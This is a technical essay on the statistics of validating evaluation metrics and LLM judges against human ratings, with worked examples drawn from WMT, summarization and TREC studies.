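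WMT (2016) changed how it computed confidence for system-level results, but the older practice of resampling human judgments is still used elsewhere. *PROVE* (2026), a benchmark for software that removes content from images and video, resamples its human-ranking data 10,000 times and describes the agreement between the metric RC-S and those rankings as "robust to sampling variation." This accounts for variation in the human rankings, but a different selection of removal methods could still produce a different correlation.

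### Summarization metrics on 16 to 58 systems

Deutsch and colleagues used three sets of human-scored summaries to test which kind of resampling gives trustworthy confidence intervals. One set, from a 2008 evaluation campaign, covered 58 systems and 48 inputs. The other two contained summaries of news articles and covered 16 and 25 systems, with 100 inputs each.

For the test, the researchers randomly split both the systems and the inputs in half. They computed a 95% interval from the first half of each and checked whether it contained the correlation observed in the second half. They repeated this 1,000 times for QAEval, a metric that scores a summary by how well it answers questions about the reference. The table shows how often the interval contained the second half's system-level Pearson correlation.

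| Method | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw items | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Redraw systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Redraw both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Deutsch and colleagues take 95% as the ideal and recommend resampling both items and systems. The figures are lower for items than for systems, which indicates that more of the uncertainty comes from the choice of systems.

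However, 95% is too high a target for this test, because the second half's correlation is also estimated from a few systems and has its own sampling error. If the two halves are equally informative and the errors are roughly normal, an interval that contains the *true* correlation 95% of the time will contain the other half's estimate only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, redrawing items alone still gives intervals that are too narrow on all three data sets. Fisher's formula does much better against this target than against 95%, and its intervals are clearly too narrow only on the largest set. Redrawing both gives intervals that are probably too wide for the true correlation on the two smaller sets, but about right for predicting the correlation in the next batch of systems, which may be the more practical goal.

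The other objection to Fisher's formula is that it assumes normality. On the set with 16 systems, the system averages of 11 of the 13 metrics failed a normality test at the 5% level, but none failed on the set with 25 systems.

Resampling both systems and items gave very wide intervals. For ROUGE-2, the interval for Kendall's τ on the 16-system set was −0.09 to 0.84. Deutsch and colleagues translate this into 9% to 54% of system pairs misordered, so the data could not rule out that ROUGE-2 does worse than chance. They add that the true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme. On the 58-system set, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74, or 13% to 26% of pairs misordered. At the time, ROUGE was the most common metric in summarization research, and these were among the largest sets of human judgments available for checking it.

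Wide intervals like these have not led to a common standard for validating metrics. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review that cites them, found that validations still differ in their correlation measures, their significance tests, and the quality and quantity of their human judgments.

### Showing that one proxy beats another

Developers of a new metric usually want to show that it is better than an old one, which takes more evidence than showing that it works at all. Testing each metric's correlation with human judgment separately does not show that one is better. Graham and Baldwin (2014) point out in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* that one correlation can differ significantly from zero and another not, even though the difference between the two is not significant.

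Because both metrics score the same systems, it is better to compare them by the difference between their correlations. If a set of systems happens to be easy to rank, both correlations rise, and this shared effect cancels in the difference. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* computes this difference on every bootstrap draw.

Machine translation researchers have mostly used a test that Williams published in 1959. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the Pearson correlations of metrics A and B with the human averages, and let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between the two metrics. The test statistic is

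$$t=\frac{(r_A-r_B)\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{AB})}}{\sqrt{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_A+r_B)^2}{4}(1-r_{AB})^3}},$$

with $K=1-r_{AB}^2-r_A^2-r_B^2+2r_{AB}r_Ar_B$, and the analyst compares it with a *t* distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom.

A difference of 0.1 between two metrics' correlations with human judgment may not be statistically significant when few systems are compared, even though it would look decisive in a results table. Suppose that metric A has a correlation of 0.95 with human judgment over ten systems, metric B has 0.85, and the metrics have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Then *t* is 1.88, just short of the 1.895 needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the metrics had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, *t* would be 3.17 and the difference would be significant. With the original three correlations but only five systems, *t* falls to 1.01, with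 a *p*-value of 0.21.

Graham and Baldwin applied the test to the metrics in WMT's 2012 campaign. Depending on the language pair, between 3% and 82% of metric pairs differed significantly. Chance would produce about 10%, because either metric in a pair can win, so the 3% for Czech to English is no evidence of any difference. Only 34% of metrics significantly outperformed BLEU for a given language pair, and none did so for every language pair. Graham and Baldwin also warn against ranking metrics by their number of significant wins. The test is more powerful when two metrics resemble each other, so a metric that resembles many others has an unfair advantage.

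Comparing the individual metrics' intervals by eye can mislead in both directions. For 13 German-to-English systems in 2015, the best metric, UPF-Cobalt, had a correlation of 0.981 and METEOR-WSD had 0.953. Their Fisher intervals were 0.94 to 0.99 and 0.85 to 0.99, so the first lies almost entirely within the second. But Graham and Liu also calculated an interval for the difference, using a method by Zou (2007) that accounts for the correlation between the metrics. That interval was 0.005 to 0.123, which excludes zero, so UPF-Cobalt was significantly better.

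The opposite mistake was more likely with WMT's own intervals, because they were so narrow. A reader who took non-overlapping intervals as proof would have found 91 significant differences in that language pair that Zou's method did not confirm. (WMT never told its readers to do this, but Graham and Liu consider it a very likely interpretation.)

#### The permutation test

Deutsch and colleagues propose a permutation test as an alternative to Williams' test. After putting the two metrics on the same scale, the analyst swaps their scores on each output with probability one half and recalculates each metric's correlation with human judgment. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference between the correlations exceeds the observed difference.

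To compare the tests' power, the researchers needed two metrics, one known to be worse than the other. They created the worse metric by computing ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, on a random fraction of each summary's words. On the 16-system set, the permutation test detected the difference most often. Williams' test and a paired bootstrap over systems and items had almost no power at the system level, regardless of how many words were left out.

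The failure of Williams' test has to do with the size of the correlations. ROUGE-1's system-level correlation with human judgment was about 0.6, and correlations near 0.6 are much less stable than those near 1. In WMT's 2019 campaign, the German-to-English metrics had an average correlation of 0.9, and Williams' test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted those correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three differences remained significant.

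The permutation test's advantage is overstated, though. After the two metrics' scores are randomly swapped over 100 items, the shuffled metrics have nearly the same system averages, about halfway between the originals, and so nearly the same correlation with human judgment. Even a small difference between the original correlations then looks extreme. If two metrics are equally good in general but make mistakes about different systems, one will correlate better with human judgment on any given eight or 16 systems, and with enough items the test will declare it significantly better. The simulation measured only power, so it could not reveal such false positives.

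Deutsch and colleagues also describe a version that swaps all of a system's scores at once, and its conclusions do extend to similar systems. However, having few systems limits how small the *p*-value can be. Four systems allow only 16 combinations of swaps, so the *p*-value can't be below 6.25%. With five systems the minimum is 3.1%.

These doubts also apply to the findings about real metrics. With the output-by-output test, QAEval and BERTScore (which compares words by their representations in a language model) beat several other metrics on two of the data sets. No other metric consistently beat every variant of ROUGE. This negative result is more reliable than the positive one, because the test is prone to false positives and still found no consistent differences.

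#### More items, same systems

Liu and colleagues estimated power from their own, much larger collection of judgments, first for comparisons between summarization systems. They repeatedly drew a set of documents from the 500 that annotators had scored, tested for a difference between two systems, and counted how often the result was significant. When two systems were one to two ROUGE-1 points apart, power was about 20% with 100 documents and 50% with 500. Samples of 50 to 100 documents, typical of the field at the time, reached 80% power only for differences above five points. None of 39 summarization papers from 2022 with a human evaluation had done a power analysis.

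They then applied the same procedure to 190 pairs of metrics, using a permutation test to compare system-level τ values on news summaries. Significant differences between metrics of similar quality were hard to find, though larger samples of documents made them easier to detect. Because every draw used the same 12 systems, the added power only helps establish which metric agrees better with humans about those 12.

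Twelve systems form 66 pairs, and only a few of them account for the differences between metrics. ROUGE-L had a τ of 0.879 and ROUGE-1 had 0.788. That gap amounts to only three pairs, since ROUGE-L misordered four and ROUGE-1 misordered seven. More documents could confirm that the gap is real for these twelve systems, but not that ROUGE-L would keep its lead on another dozen systems.

A different measure of agreement can also make comparisons between metrics more sensitive. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation* (2024) introduced soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how certain the order of each pair of systems is under the metric and under the human scores. Plain pairwise accuracy can take only a few distinct values, so many metrics tie. The soft version separated more of them and changed less when the number of systems or text segments changed. WMT adopted it for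 its 2024 campaign.

### Ten thousand hybrid systems

Graham and Liu proposed a way to get more systems without building or rating any. Take two translation systems and make a hybrid by choosing, for each segment of the test set, the translation from one or the other. With *n* systems and *m* segments there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot 2^m$$

ways to do this, so even five systems and 3,000 segments allow an astronomical number of hybrids. The human score of a hybrid costs nothing extra. If raters have scored each translation on its own on an absolute scale, the hybrid's score is simply the mean of the ratings for the translations it contains.

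They tested this on 12 Spanish-to-English systems from WMT's 2012 campaign, each with at least 1,500 ratings, and drew 10,000 hybrids. Over the original 12 systems, the best metric, TerrorCat, was not significantly better than the runner-up, with a confidence interval for the difference of −0.019 to 0.155. Over the hybrids, the interval narrowed to 0.028 to 0.030, and all but one of the pairs among 15 metrics differed significantly. WMT adopted the method and had participants score 10,000 systems in 2016. WMT (2018) still used hybrids.

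The intervals are this narrow only because the calculation counts each hybrid as a separate system. Every translation in a hybrid comes from one of its two parents. If a coin flip picks the parent for each of 3,000 segments, each parent will nearly always supply between 48% and 52% of them. The hybrid's average proxy and human scores will therefore both lie close to the midpoint between its parents' averages. Five systems form ten pairs, so 10,000 hybrids of them fall into ten tight clusters.

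A little algebra shows what happens to the correlation. Write $d_i$ for the difference between system *i*'s proxy average and the mean over all systems, and $e_i$ for the same difference in the human averages. The sum of products over all the midpoints is

$$\sum_{i<j}\frac{d_i+d_j}{2}\cdot\frac{e_i+e_j}{2}=\frac{n-2}{4}\sum_i d_ie_i.$$

The sums of squares in the denominator of Pearson's *r* change by the same factor, (*n* − 2)/4, so the factor cancels. For a metric that averages scores over segments, the correlation over the midpoints therefore equals the correlation over the original *n* systems. Mixing the parents in other proportions gives the same result, as long as the proportion does not depend on which systems are mixed.

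In Graham and Liu's results, the metrics' correlations with human judgments changed little between the 12 systems and the 10,000 hybrids. BLEU's went from 0.741 to 0.744 and TerrorCat's from 0.971 to 0.960, and the largest change for any of the 15 metrics was 0.048. Ten metrics changed rank, which Graham and Liu present as a sign that conclusions from 12 systems are risky. But the hybrids contain no information about a thirteenth system, so the changes can only reflect how the metrics score particular segments and combinations of them.

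Hybrids can still be useful for studying a metric on a fixed set of systems. A plot of the 10,000 hybrids showed that below 20 BLEU points, hybrids of widely different human-rated quality had almost the same BLEU score, which would have been hard to see with only the 12 original systems. The wide interval from those 12 still applies to claims about other systems. Graham and Liu repeated the analysis with ten sets of 10,000 hybrids and got the same ranking of metrics every time, but all ten sets mixed the same 12 systems.

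## Reanalyses that change which systems are compared

A proxy's correlation with human judgment depends on the set of systems as well as on the proxy. With errors of the same size, a proxy can have a correlation near 1 on one set of systems and near 0 on another. Suppose a proxy and human raters score five systems on the same 100-point scale, and the proxy's averages differ from the human averages by +4, −1, −3, +2 and −2 points. The table shows these errors first for systems 15 points apart and then for systems one point apart.

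| System | Proxy's error | Human (wide) | Proxy (wide) | Human (close) | Proxy (close) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | 20 | 24 | 48 | 52 |
| B | −1 | 35 | 34 | 49 | 48 |
| C | −3 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 47 |
| D | +2 | 65 | 67 | 51 | 53 |
| E | −2 | 80 | 78 | 52 | 50 |

The proxy ranks the widely spaced systems perfectly, with a Pearson's *r* of 0.99. Among the close systems, it misorders five of the ten pairs, so Kendall's τ is 0. Spearman's coefficient for these systems is 0.1 and Pearson's *r* is 0.06.

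Statisticians call this effect range restriction. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to quality and have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and the human averages have standard deviation $\sigma_H$, then over a large population of systems

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_e^2/\sigma_H^2}}.$$

A proxy's correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.72 on systems with half the spread in quality, and to 0.46 on systems with a quarter of it. The share of misordered pairs rises from 14% to 24% and then 35%. These are the true values, so testing more of the close systems would only estimate the lower correlation more precisely.

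The effect can be large. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) had experts grade translations of two texts by the ancient Greek physician Galen. On the text where quality varied widely (a standard deviation of 26.2 points), BERTScore's correlation with the expert grades was 0.85. No automatic metric correlated significantly with the grades on the other text, where nearly all the translations were good (a standard deviation of 4.8 points). If errors were the same size on both texts, the formula would give a drop from 0.85 to 0.28. These correlations are across individual translations rather than system averages, but the same formula applies.

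*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes collecting summaries from diverse systems as a common strategy for covering different kinds of error. One data set it reviews mixes models of 220 million and 540 billion parameters and includes checkpoints trained for only 250 steps. Including such different systems is a sensible way to find out what a metric misses, but the wider range also raises the metric's correlation with human judgments.

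### Outliers at WMT 2019

A single very bad system can widen the range by itself. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, measured this effect in WMT's 2019 campaign. Most language pairs had 10 to 15 systems, and where annotators were plentiful each system received about 1,500 to 2,500 human ratings. They looked for outliers in the human scores *s* as follows:

1. Compute the median absolute deviation, MAD = 1.483 × median(|*s* − median(*s*)|). The factor 1.483 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normal data.
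2. Give each system the robust score *z* = (*s* − median(*s*))/MAD.
3. Discard systems with *z* above 2.5 or below −2.5.

For seven systems with human averages of 50, 70, 72, 73, 75, 76 and 78, the median is 73 and the MAD is 4.4, so the worst system has *z* = −5.2 and is removed. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, its *z* would be only −2.2 and it would stay, because its own low score inflates the standard deviation. Mathur and colleagues deliberately ignored the metric scores at this step, because a large disagreement between humans and a metric may be a metric error, which a validation should count.

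The table gives Pearson correlations before and after the removal. YiSi-1 uses a language model's representations to compare a translation with a human reference, and YiSi-2 compares the translation directly with the source text.

| Language pair | Systems | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22, then 20 | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German | 22, then 20 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
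| English–German | 22, then 20 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11, then 9 | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Finnish | 12, then 11 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gujarati–English | 11, then 10 | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 came entirely from two systems. Among the other 20 English–German systems, its scores were unrelated to human judgment. Fisher's formula gives an interval of roughly 0.8 to 0.97 for the original figure, so a respectable *n* of 22 was no protection. Two systems far below the rest violate the formula's assumption of normality. (Redrawing the systems would have raised the alarm, since about one redraw in eight leaves out both outliers.)

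Outliers also hide differences between metrics. BLEU's correlation is 0.02 lower than YiSi-1's with all 22 systems and 0.11 lower without the outliers. The effect of removing outliers also depends on the implementation of BLEU. The correlation for the one in the table falls to 0.81, while the correlation for another falls from 0.92 to 0.42. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the English–German systems at random, and every metric they tested had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the draw included the worst system.

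Removing a system can also raise the correlation. Most metrics scored the worst Gujarati–English system too high, and dropping it raised BLEU's correlation with human judgments from 0.83 to 0.97. Because the metrics' scores for that system were wrong, the higher correlation alone would overstate their accuracy, so readers need both figures.

### Four systems at a time

The 2019 campaign also seemed to show that metrics stop working once translations are good. Its organizers ranked the systems by human score and recomputed each metric's correlation with those scores over the top *N*, down to the best four. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell toward zero or below as *N* shrank.

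Mathur and colleagues doubted this explanation. If quality were the cause, the decline should appear in the four language pairs whose best systems were close to human translators. The correlation did fall for German–English and English–German, but it stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

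The top-*N* analysis changes both the number of systems and their quality. To hold the number constant, Mathur and colleagues slid a window of four systems along the human ranking, from the worst four to the best. For German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 over the top four. Both windows contain the systems ranked second, third and fourth. Replacing one system can flip the coefficient only if these three have nearly equal scores, so that the remaining system determines the correlation. The correlation for ESIM, a metric trained on sentence representations, moved in the opposite direction.

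Swings of this size are unsurprising with four systems. If a metric is unrelated to quality and the averages are normally distributed, Pearson's *r* over four systems is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Larger windows gave steadier correlations with no consistent trend from weak systems to strong ones. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few for this method to show whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve. The low correlations among the top systems therefore do not show that metrics fail on strong systems, though metrics might still do so.

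### How large a gain must be before humans agree

Mathur and colleagues also examined all 1,362 pairs of systems that shared a language pair in 2019. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the human scores differed significantly and whether the metric scores did.

When the BLEU difference was not significant, human raters still found one system significantly better in half of the pairs. When it was significant but below 3 points, raters found no significant difference in more than half. For differences of 3 to 5 points, they judged about a quarter of the pairs to be of similar quality. Published papers typically reported gains of 1 to 2 points, which matched a real improvement only about half the time. The pattern was the same when only neural systems from research teams were compared. YiSi-1, ESIM and chrF (which compares sequences of characters) made fewer errors than BLEU, but over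 half of any metric's errors were common to all five metrics compared, so agreement from a second metric is weak confirmation of the first.

Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, because a couple of thousand human ratings can be too few to detect a real difference.

WMT now publishes thresholds of this kind for current metrics. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, pooled 14 language pairs with around 20 systems each. They fitted a curve to predict the probability of a significant difference in human scores from the gap in metric scores, and set the threshold at the gap where that probability reaches 80%. They did the same for significant differences in the metric's own scores.

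| Metric | Gap for a significant metric difference | Gap for a significant human difference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| COMET22, trained on past human ratings | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| TASER-Ref, based on OpenAI's o3 | 1.1 | 4.2 |

The metrics use different scales, so only the ratio within a row is meaningful. For all four metrics, including GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref, which agreed best with humans at the system level that year, a gap has to be three to four times as large to predict a significant difference in human scores as to be significant on the metric itself. A significance test on the metric only shows whether the metric would score the same system higher on other test sentences. Lavie and colleagues warn against using the thresholds in place of human evaluation, and a pooled threshold may be wrong for any one language.

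LLM judges produce similar false alarms in search evaluation. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) compared relevance labels from GPT-4 with human labels in five years of a TREC evaluation with 35 to 100 search systems a year. The two sets of labels covered different queries, so the comparison used an equal number of queries from each. Of the pairs of systems with no significant difference under the human labels, 36% to 72% differed significantly under GPT-4's, depending on the year and the measure. The paper did not compare the human labels with a second set of human labels on other queries. Those would also have disagreed to some extent, so the percentages are an upper limit on the disagreement caused by the judge itself.

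### Half a ROUGE point

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) objected to two mismatches between how researchers validate summarization metrics and how they use them. They studied the sets of 16 and 25 systems from their 2021 resampling study.

Researchers compare systems on the whole test set of 11,490 news articles, but validations had calculated the metric's averages on only the 100 articles that humans had judged. Scoring the full test set, which takes almost no extra effort, cut the variance of the metric's averages by about 99%. The confidence intervals for τ narrowed by 51% on average for the 16 systems and by 16% for the 25 systems. These intervals come from resampling only the articles. The human rankings were still unstable. Rankings from two random draws of 100 judged articles had a τ of only about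 0.8 to 0.85 with each other.

The other mismatch is in how far apart the compared systems are. In a survey of recent papers, Deutsch and colleagues found that a new summarizer beat earlier work by 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on average, whereas many pairs in the validation sets were 5 or 10 points apart. When they recalculated τ using only pairs within 0.5 points of each other, it fell from 0.45 to 0.08 for the 16 systems and from 0.73 to 0.0 for the 25 systems, which means ROUGE-1 did about as well as chance at the size of improvement researchers usually report.

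That result rests on very few pairs. Sixteen systems form 120 pairs, of which about 24 were within half a point. For 24 pairs, a τ of 0.08 corresponds to 13 ranked correctly and 11 incorrectly. Even if the pairs were independent, which they are not, the true share of correct pairs could be anywhere from about 33% to 74%. Deutsch and colleagues call these figures best estimates and doubt that there are enough human judgments to separate systems this close.

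The low figure can also be explained without assuming that ROUGE is especially weak on close pairs. In the bivariate normal model, a metric with an overall τ of 0.45 should have a τ of about 0.09 on the closest fifth of pairs, almost exactly what Deutsch and colleagues observed. Even a much better metric, with an overall τ of 0.77, should have a τ of only about 0.26 on those pairs. BERTScore had that overall τ on the same systems and reached 0.42 on the closest pairs, though this was also based on only about 24 pairs. The reanalysis is best read as restating the headline correlation in terms of an actual decision.

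### LLM judges on close models

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, extended the analysis to LLM judges. They ranked 18 models with 12 judges and compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The best combinations of judge and prompts produced rankings that had Spearman correlations above 0.9 with the Arena's.

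They then kept only pairs of models within a chosen distance in Arena rating, and dropped every pair whose confidence intervals in the human ratings overlapped. The second filter rules out the explanation that humans could not tell the models apart either. As the distance shrank, τ fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o judging answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, τ was 0.25 lower for models about 40 rating points apart, a gap at which the better model wins roughly 56% of votes. A fall of that size adds about 12 percentage points to the share of misordered pairs. JudgeArena, a recent evaluation that uses LLM judges, also found lower correlations among today's top models.

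Search evaluation has more systems to compare. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reexamined an LLM judge called Umbrela on 75 systems from TREC's 2024 campaign. Kendall's τ with the human ranking was 0.89 over all 75 systems and about 0.85 over the top 60, but 0.51 over the top 20 and 0.56 over the top 15. The system ranked first by the judge was fifth under human assessment, and the system ranked first by humans was sixth under the judge. The standard 95% confidence interval for a τ of 0.51 over 20 systems runs from about 0.23 to 0.71, so chance in the choice of systems does not easily explain the drop from 0.89. Noise in the human ranking may explain part of it, since people had judged only 27 queries.

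These studies don't separate the effect of closely ranked models from the effect of small *n*. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) did so in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, though they mainly compared benchmarks with one another rather than with human ratings. For a given number of models, they drew some sets at random and others from adjacent places anywhere in the ranking. The adjacent models always produced lower agreement, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. In small random sets, the correlation was erratic but not systematically low, so the drop comes from the closeness of the models.

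One apparent exception is *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method that grades written reports with automatically generated questions and answers. Cutting the evaluation from 59 systems to the 12 that the competing teams had marked as their top priority changed its τ by only 0.01, less than for other methods. But a priority label is only the team's guess at quality, and taking one system per team also removes near-duplicates, which can make the remaining systems easier to tell apart. The test may therefore not have restricted the range of quality much.

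### When wide spacing is the right test

Validating a proxy on widely spaced systems is legitimate if the user only needs it to get large differences right, for example to screen out broken models or to choose between a tiny model and a huge one. Removing the easy pairs would test whether the proxy can separate similar systems, which this user doesn't need it to do. Perlitz and colleagues recommend reporting agreement at several levels of closeness because some users care about the very best models and others only about telling strong from weak. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* cites evidence that word-overlap metrics are better at identifying poor systems than at separating medium from good ones.

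Deutsch and colleagues extend the defense to a whole field's progress over time. When two systems differ by only half a point, ROUGE may be close to chance at picking the better one. But many such gains add up to a gap of several points, and ROUGE usually ranks systems that far apart correctly. This holds only if the gains come from better summaries and not from fitting the metric.

The defense fails when the coarse validation is used to support a fine decision, such as choosing between two checkpoints of the same model. It also fails when the wide spacing comes from one or two systems, because they provide only one or two tests of whether the proxy gives bad systems low scores. YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 for English–German came mostly from correctly giving the worst system a low score. That result doesn't show that YiSi-2 reliably catches terrible translations. In the same campaign, it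 gave a very high score to a poor English–Russian system, and its correlation for that language pair was −0.77.

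## Agreement on single outputs and agreement on system averages

A validation that covers only ten systems may still include thousands of outputs with human ratings. Treating each of 5,000 outputs as a data point gives a correlation with a very narrow confidence interval, but that correlation measures agreement on single outputs. Agreement on system averages depends on different errors, so a proxy can rank systems almost perfectly despite being nearly useless on single outputs, or rank them badly despite doing well on single outputs.

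### A model with item noise and system bias

Suppose each score is the system's true quality plus noise specific to that output. For system *i* and item *j*, the human score and the proxy score are

$$h_{ij}=s_i+e_{ij},\qquad x_{ij}=s_i+u_{ij}.$$

True quality $s_i$ has variance $\sigma_s^2$ across systems, and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The two scores of an output have only the system's quality in common, so their covariance is $\sigma_s^2$. Over all outputs of all systems pooled together, the item-level correlation is therefore

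$$r_{\text{item}}=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Averaging over *m* items leaves the covariance unchanged and divides the noise variance by *m*, which gives the system-level correlation

$$r_{\text{sys}}=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2/m}.$$

If the noise variance is nine times the system variance, the item-level correlation is 0.10, but averaging the same scores over 500 items raises the correlation to 0.98.

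Now give the proxy a bias $b_i$ for or against each system, so that $x_{ij}=s_i+b_i+u_{ij}$. An LLM judge might like one company's writing style, for example. Let the bias be unrelated to quality, with variance $\sigma_b^2$. It is the same on every output of a system, so averaging does not reduce it:

$$r_{\text{sys}}=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2/m)(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2/m)}}.$$

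Setting *m* = 1 gives the item-level correlation. The table covers the case where the bias varies as much across systems as true quality does.

| Items per system | Correlation without system bias | Correlation with system bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (item level) | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 0.706 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.707 |

The bias barely changes the item-level correlation, but it limits the system-level correlation to about 0.71, no matter how many items the evaluators add. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of output pairs that the proxy and humans rank in the same order falls from 53.2% to 53.0%, while the share of system pairs falls from 94% to 75% with 500 items per system.

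Detecting the drop from 0.10 to 0.095 with 80% power would take roughly 350,000 rated outputs. The analyst would also have to know that an unbiased proxy would have scored exactly 0.10, which nobody knows in practice.

Real proxies usually score some good outputs above bad ones within a system, so their noise is correlated with the human noise. If that correlation is 0.8, the item-level correlation is 0.82 without the system bias and 0.78 with it, but the bias still keeps the system-level correlation from rising above 0.71 in the long run. High item-level agreement, such as the 83% that the image-generation benchmark GenEval had with human annotators at release, therefore doesn't rule out this error.

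An agreement figure pooled over thousands of item labels cannot rule out the error that matters for ranking. The labels are more useful when sorted by system. The average difference between proxy and human scores on one system's outputs estimates the proxy's bias for that system, and 500 labels are enough to detect a bias of the size in the table. Prediction-powered estimates use such differences to correct the proxy's averages. But the labels give no direct information about the bias for a system that nobody has rated, and estimating how much the bias varies between systems requires labels from more systems.

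### Shared difficulty

Pooling outputs can also make a proxy look better than it is, because some items are hard for every system. For example, every system may translate a sentence full of idioms poorly, and both the raters and the proxy will then give low scores.

Suppose difficulty $d_j$ affects the human scores, so that $h_{ij}=s_i+d_j+e_{ij}$, and has ten times the variance of system quality. Take a proxy that responds only to difficulty, $x_{ij}=d_j+u_{ij}$, and cannot tell the systems apart at all. With the same noise as before, its pooled item-level correlation with the human scores is

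$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{(10+9)(1+10+9)}}=0.51.$$

A proxy whose scores reflect only item difficulty and noise has a system-level correlation of zero with human judgments. All the systems are tested on the same items, so difficulty shifts every system's average by the same amount, and the proxy's averages differ only by noise.

Deutsch and colleagues present an alternative coefficient that avoids this problem by correlating scores within each item. Difficulty is constant within an item, so it drops out. The useless proxy's correlation then falls from 0.51 to 0. The unbiased proxy from the first model would have a correlation of 0.10 within items, but 0.55 if difficulty affected both scores and the analyst pooled them.

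Metrics trained on past human ratings could easily learn to predict how hard a text is to translate. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, built "sentinel metrics" to look for flaws in the way WMT validates translation metrics. They found that WMT's procedure favored metrics trained to imitate human ratings, and raised the concern that the best metrics may rely on spurious correlations in their training data. A metric that gave low scores to anything that looks hard to translate would be relying on one such correlation.

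### Noise in the human averages

A proxy that predicted every system's true quality exactly would still not reach a correlation of 1, because the human averages are themselves estimates. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, make this point about metrics for natural language generation (NLG). Statisticians call the effect attenuation. If the errors in the human averages are independent of the proxy, then

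$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_H},\qquad R_H=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2/m}.$$

The reliability $R_H$ is the share of the variance in the human averages that comes from real differences between systems. If the noise variance of a single rating is nine times the variance between systems, ten ratings per system give an $R_H$ of 0.53, and a perfect proxy would have a correlation of about 0.73 with the human averages. With 500 ratings per system, the correlation would be 0.99, but it would fall to 0.88 if the standard deviation of system quality were a quarter as large. Some of the low correlations among top systems come from this rating noise.

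Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_H}$ gives an estimate of the true correlation. But the reliability $R_H$ depends on the variance of quality across systems, and a few systems give a very poor estimate of that variance.

Suppose five systems have human averages with a variance of 2.5, of which noise accounts for 1.0. The estimated reliability is then 0.6. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.9 means dividing it by the square root of the reliability, 0.77, which gives an impossible correlation of 1.16. If the averages are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their variance runs from 0.9 to 20.6. The upper end implies a reliability of 0.95 and hardly any correction. The lower end is below the noise variance, so the data are also compatible with no real differences between the systems, in which case there is nothing to correct. Even with 20 systems and the same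 estimates, the correction could plausibly multiply the correlation by 1.1 to 1.8.

The correction also assumes that noise only lowers the observed correlation, but noise shared by the human and proxy scores can raise it. Human raters and the proxy usually score the same outputs, so a system that happened to do well on those items gets an inflated average from both. If the noise terms in the model have a correlation of 0.8 and each system has ten items, an unbiased proxy gets an observed correlation of 0.91. Correcting for human noise raises this to 1.25, which is impossible for a correlation. It is safer to report the uncorrected correlation along with an estimate of the reliability.

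### Nine systems and two thousand texts

Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, calculated both kinds of correlation on the same data. Nine systems turned 223 sets of database facts into text, and crowdworkers rated each text three times for adequacy (whether it gives the facts correctly), grammar and fluency. Shimorina compared the ratings with the automatic metrics BLEU, METEOR and TER.

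Across the nine systems, METEOR's Spearman correlation with adequacy was the only significant one among the nine combinations of metric and human criterion. Across the roughly 2,000 individual texts, all nine correlations were significant at the 0.1% level. METEOR's correlation with adequacy was 0.73, and the others ranged from 0.49 to 0.59.

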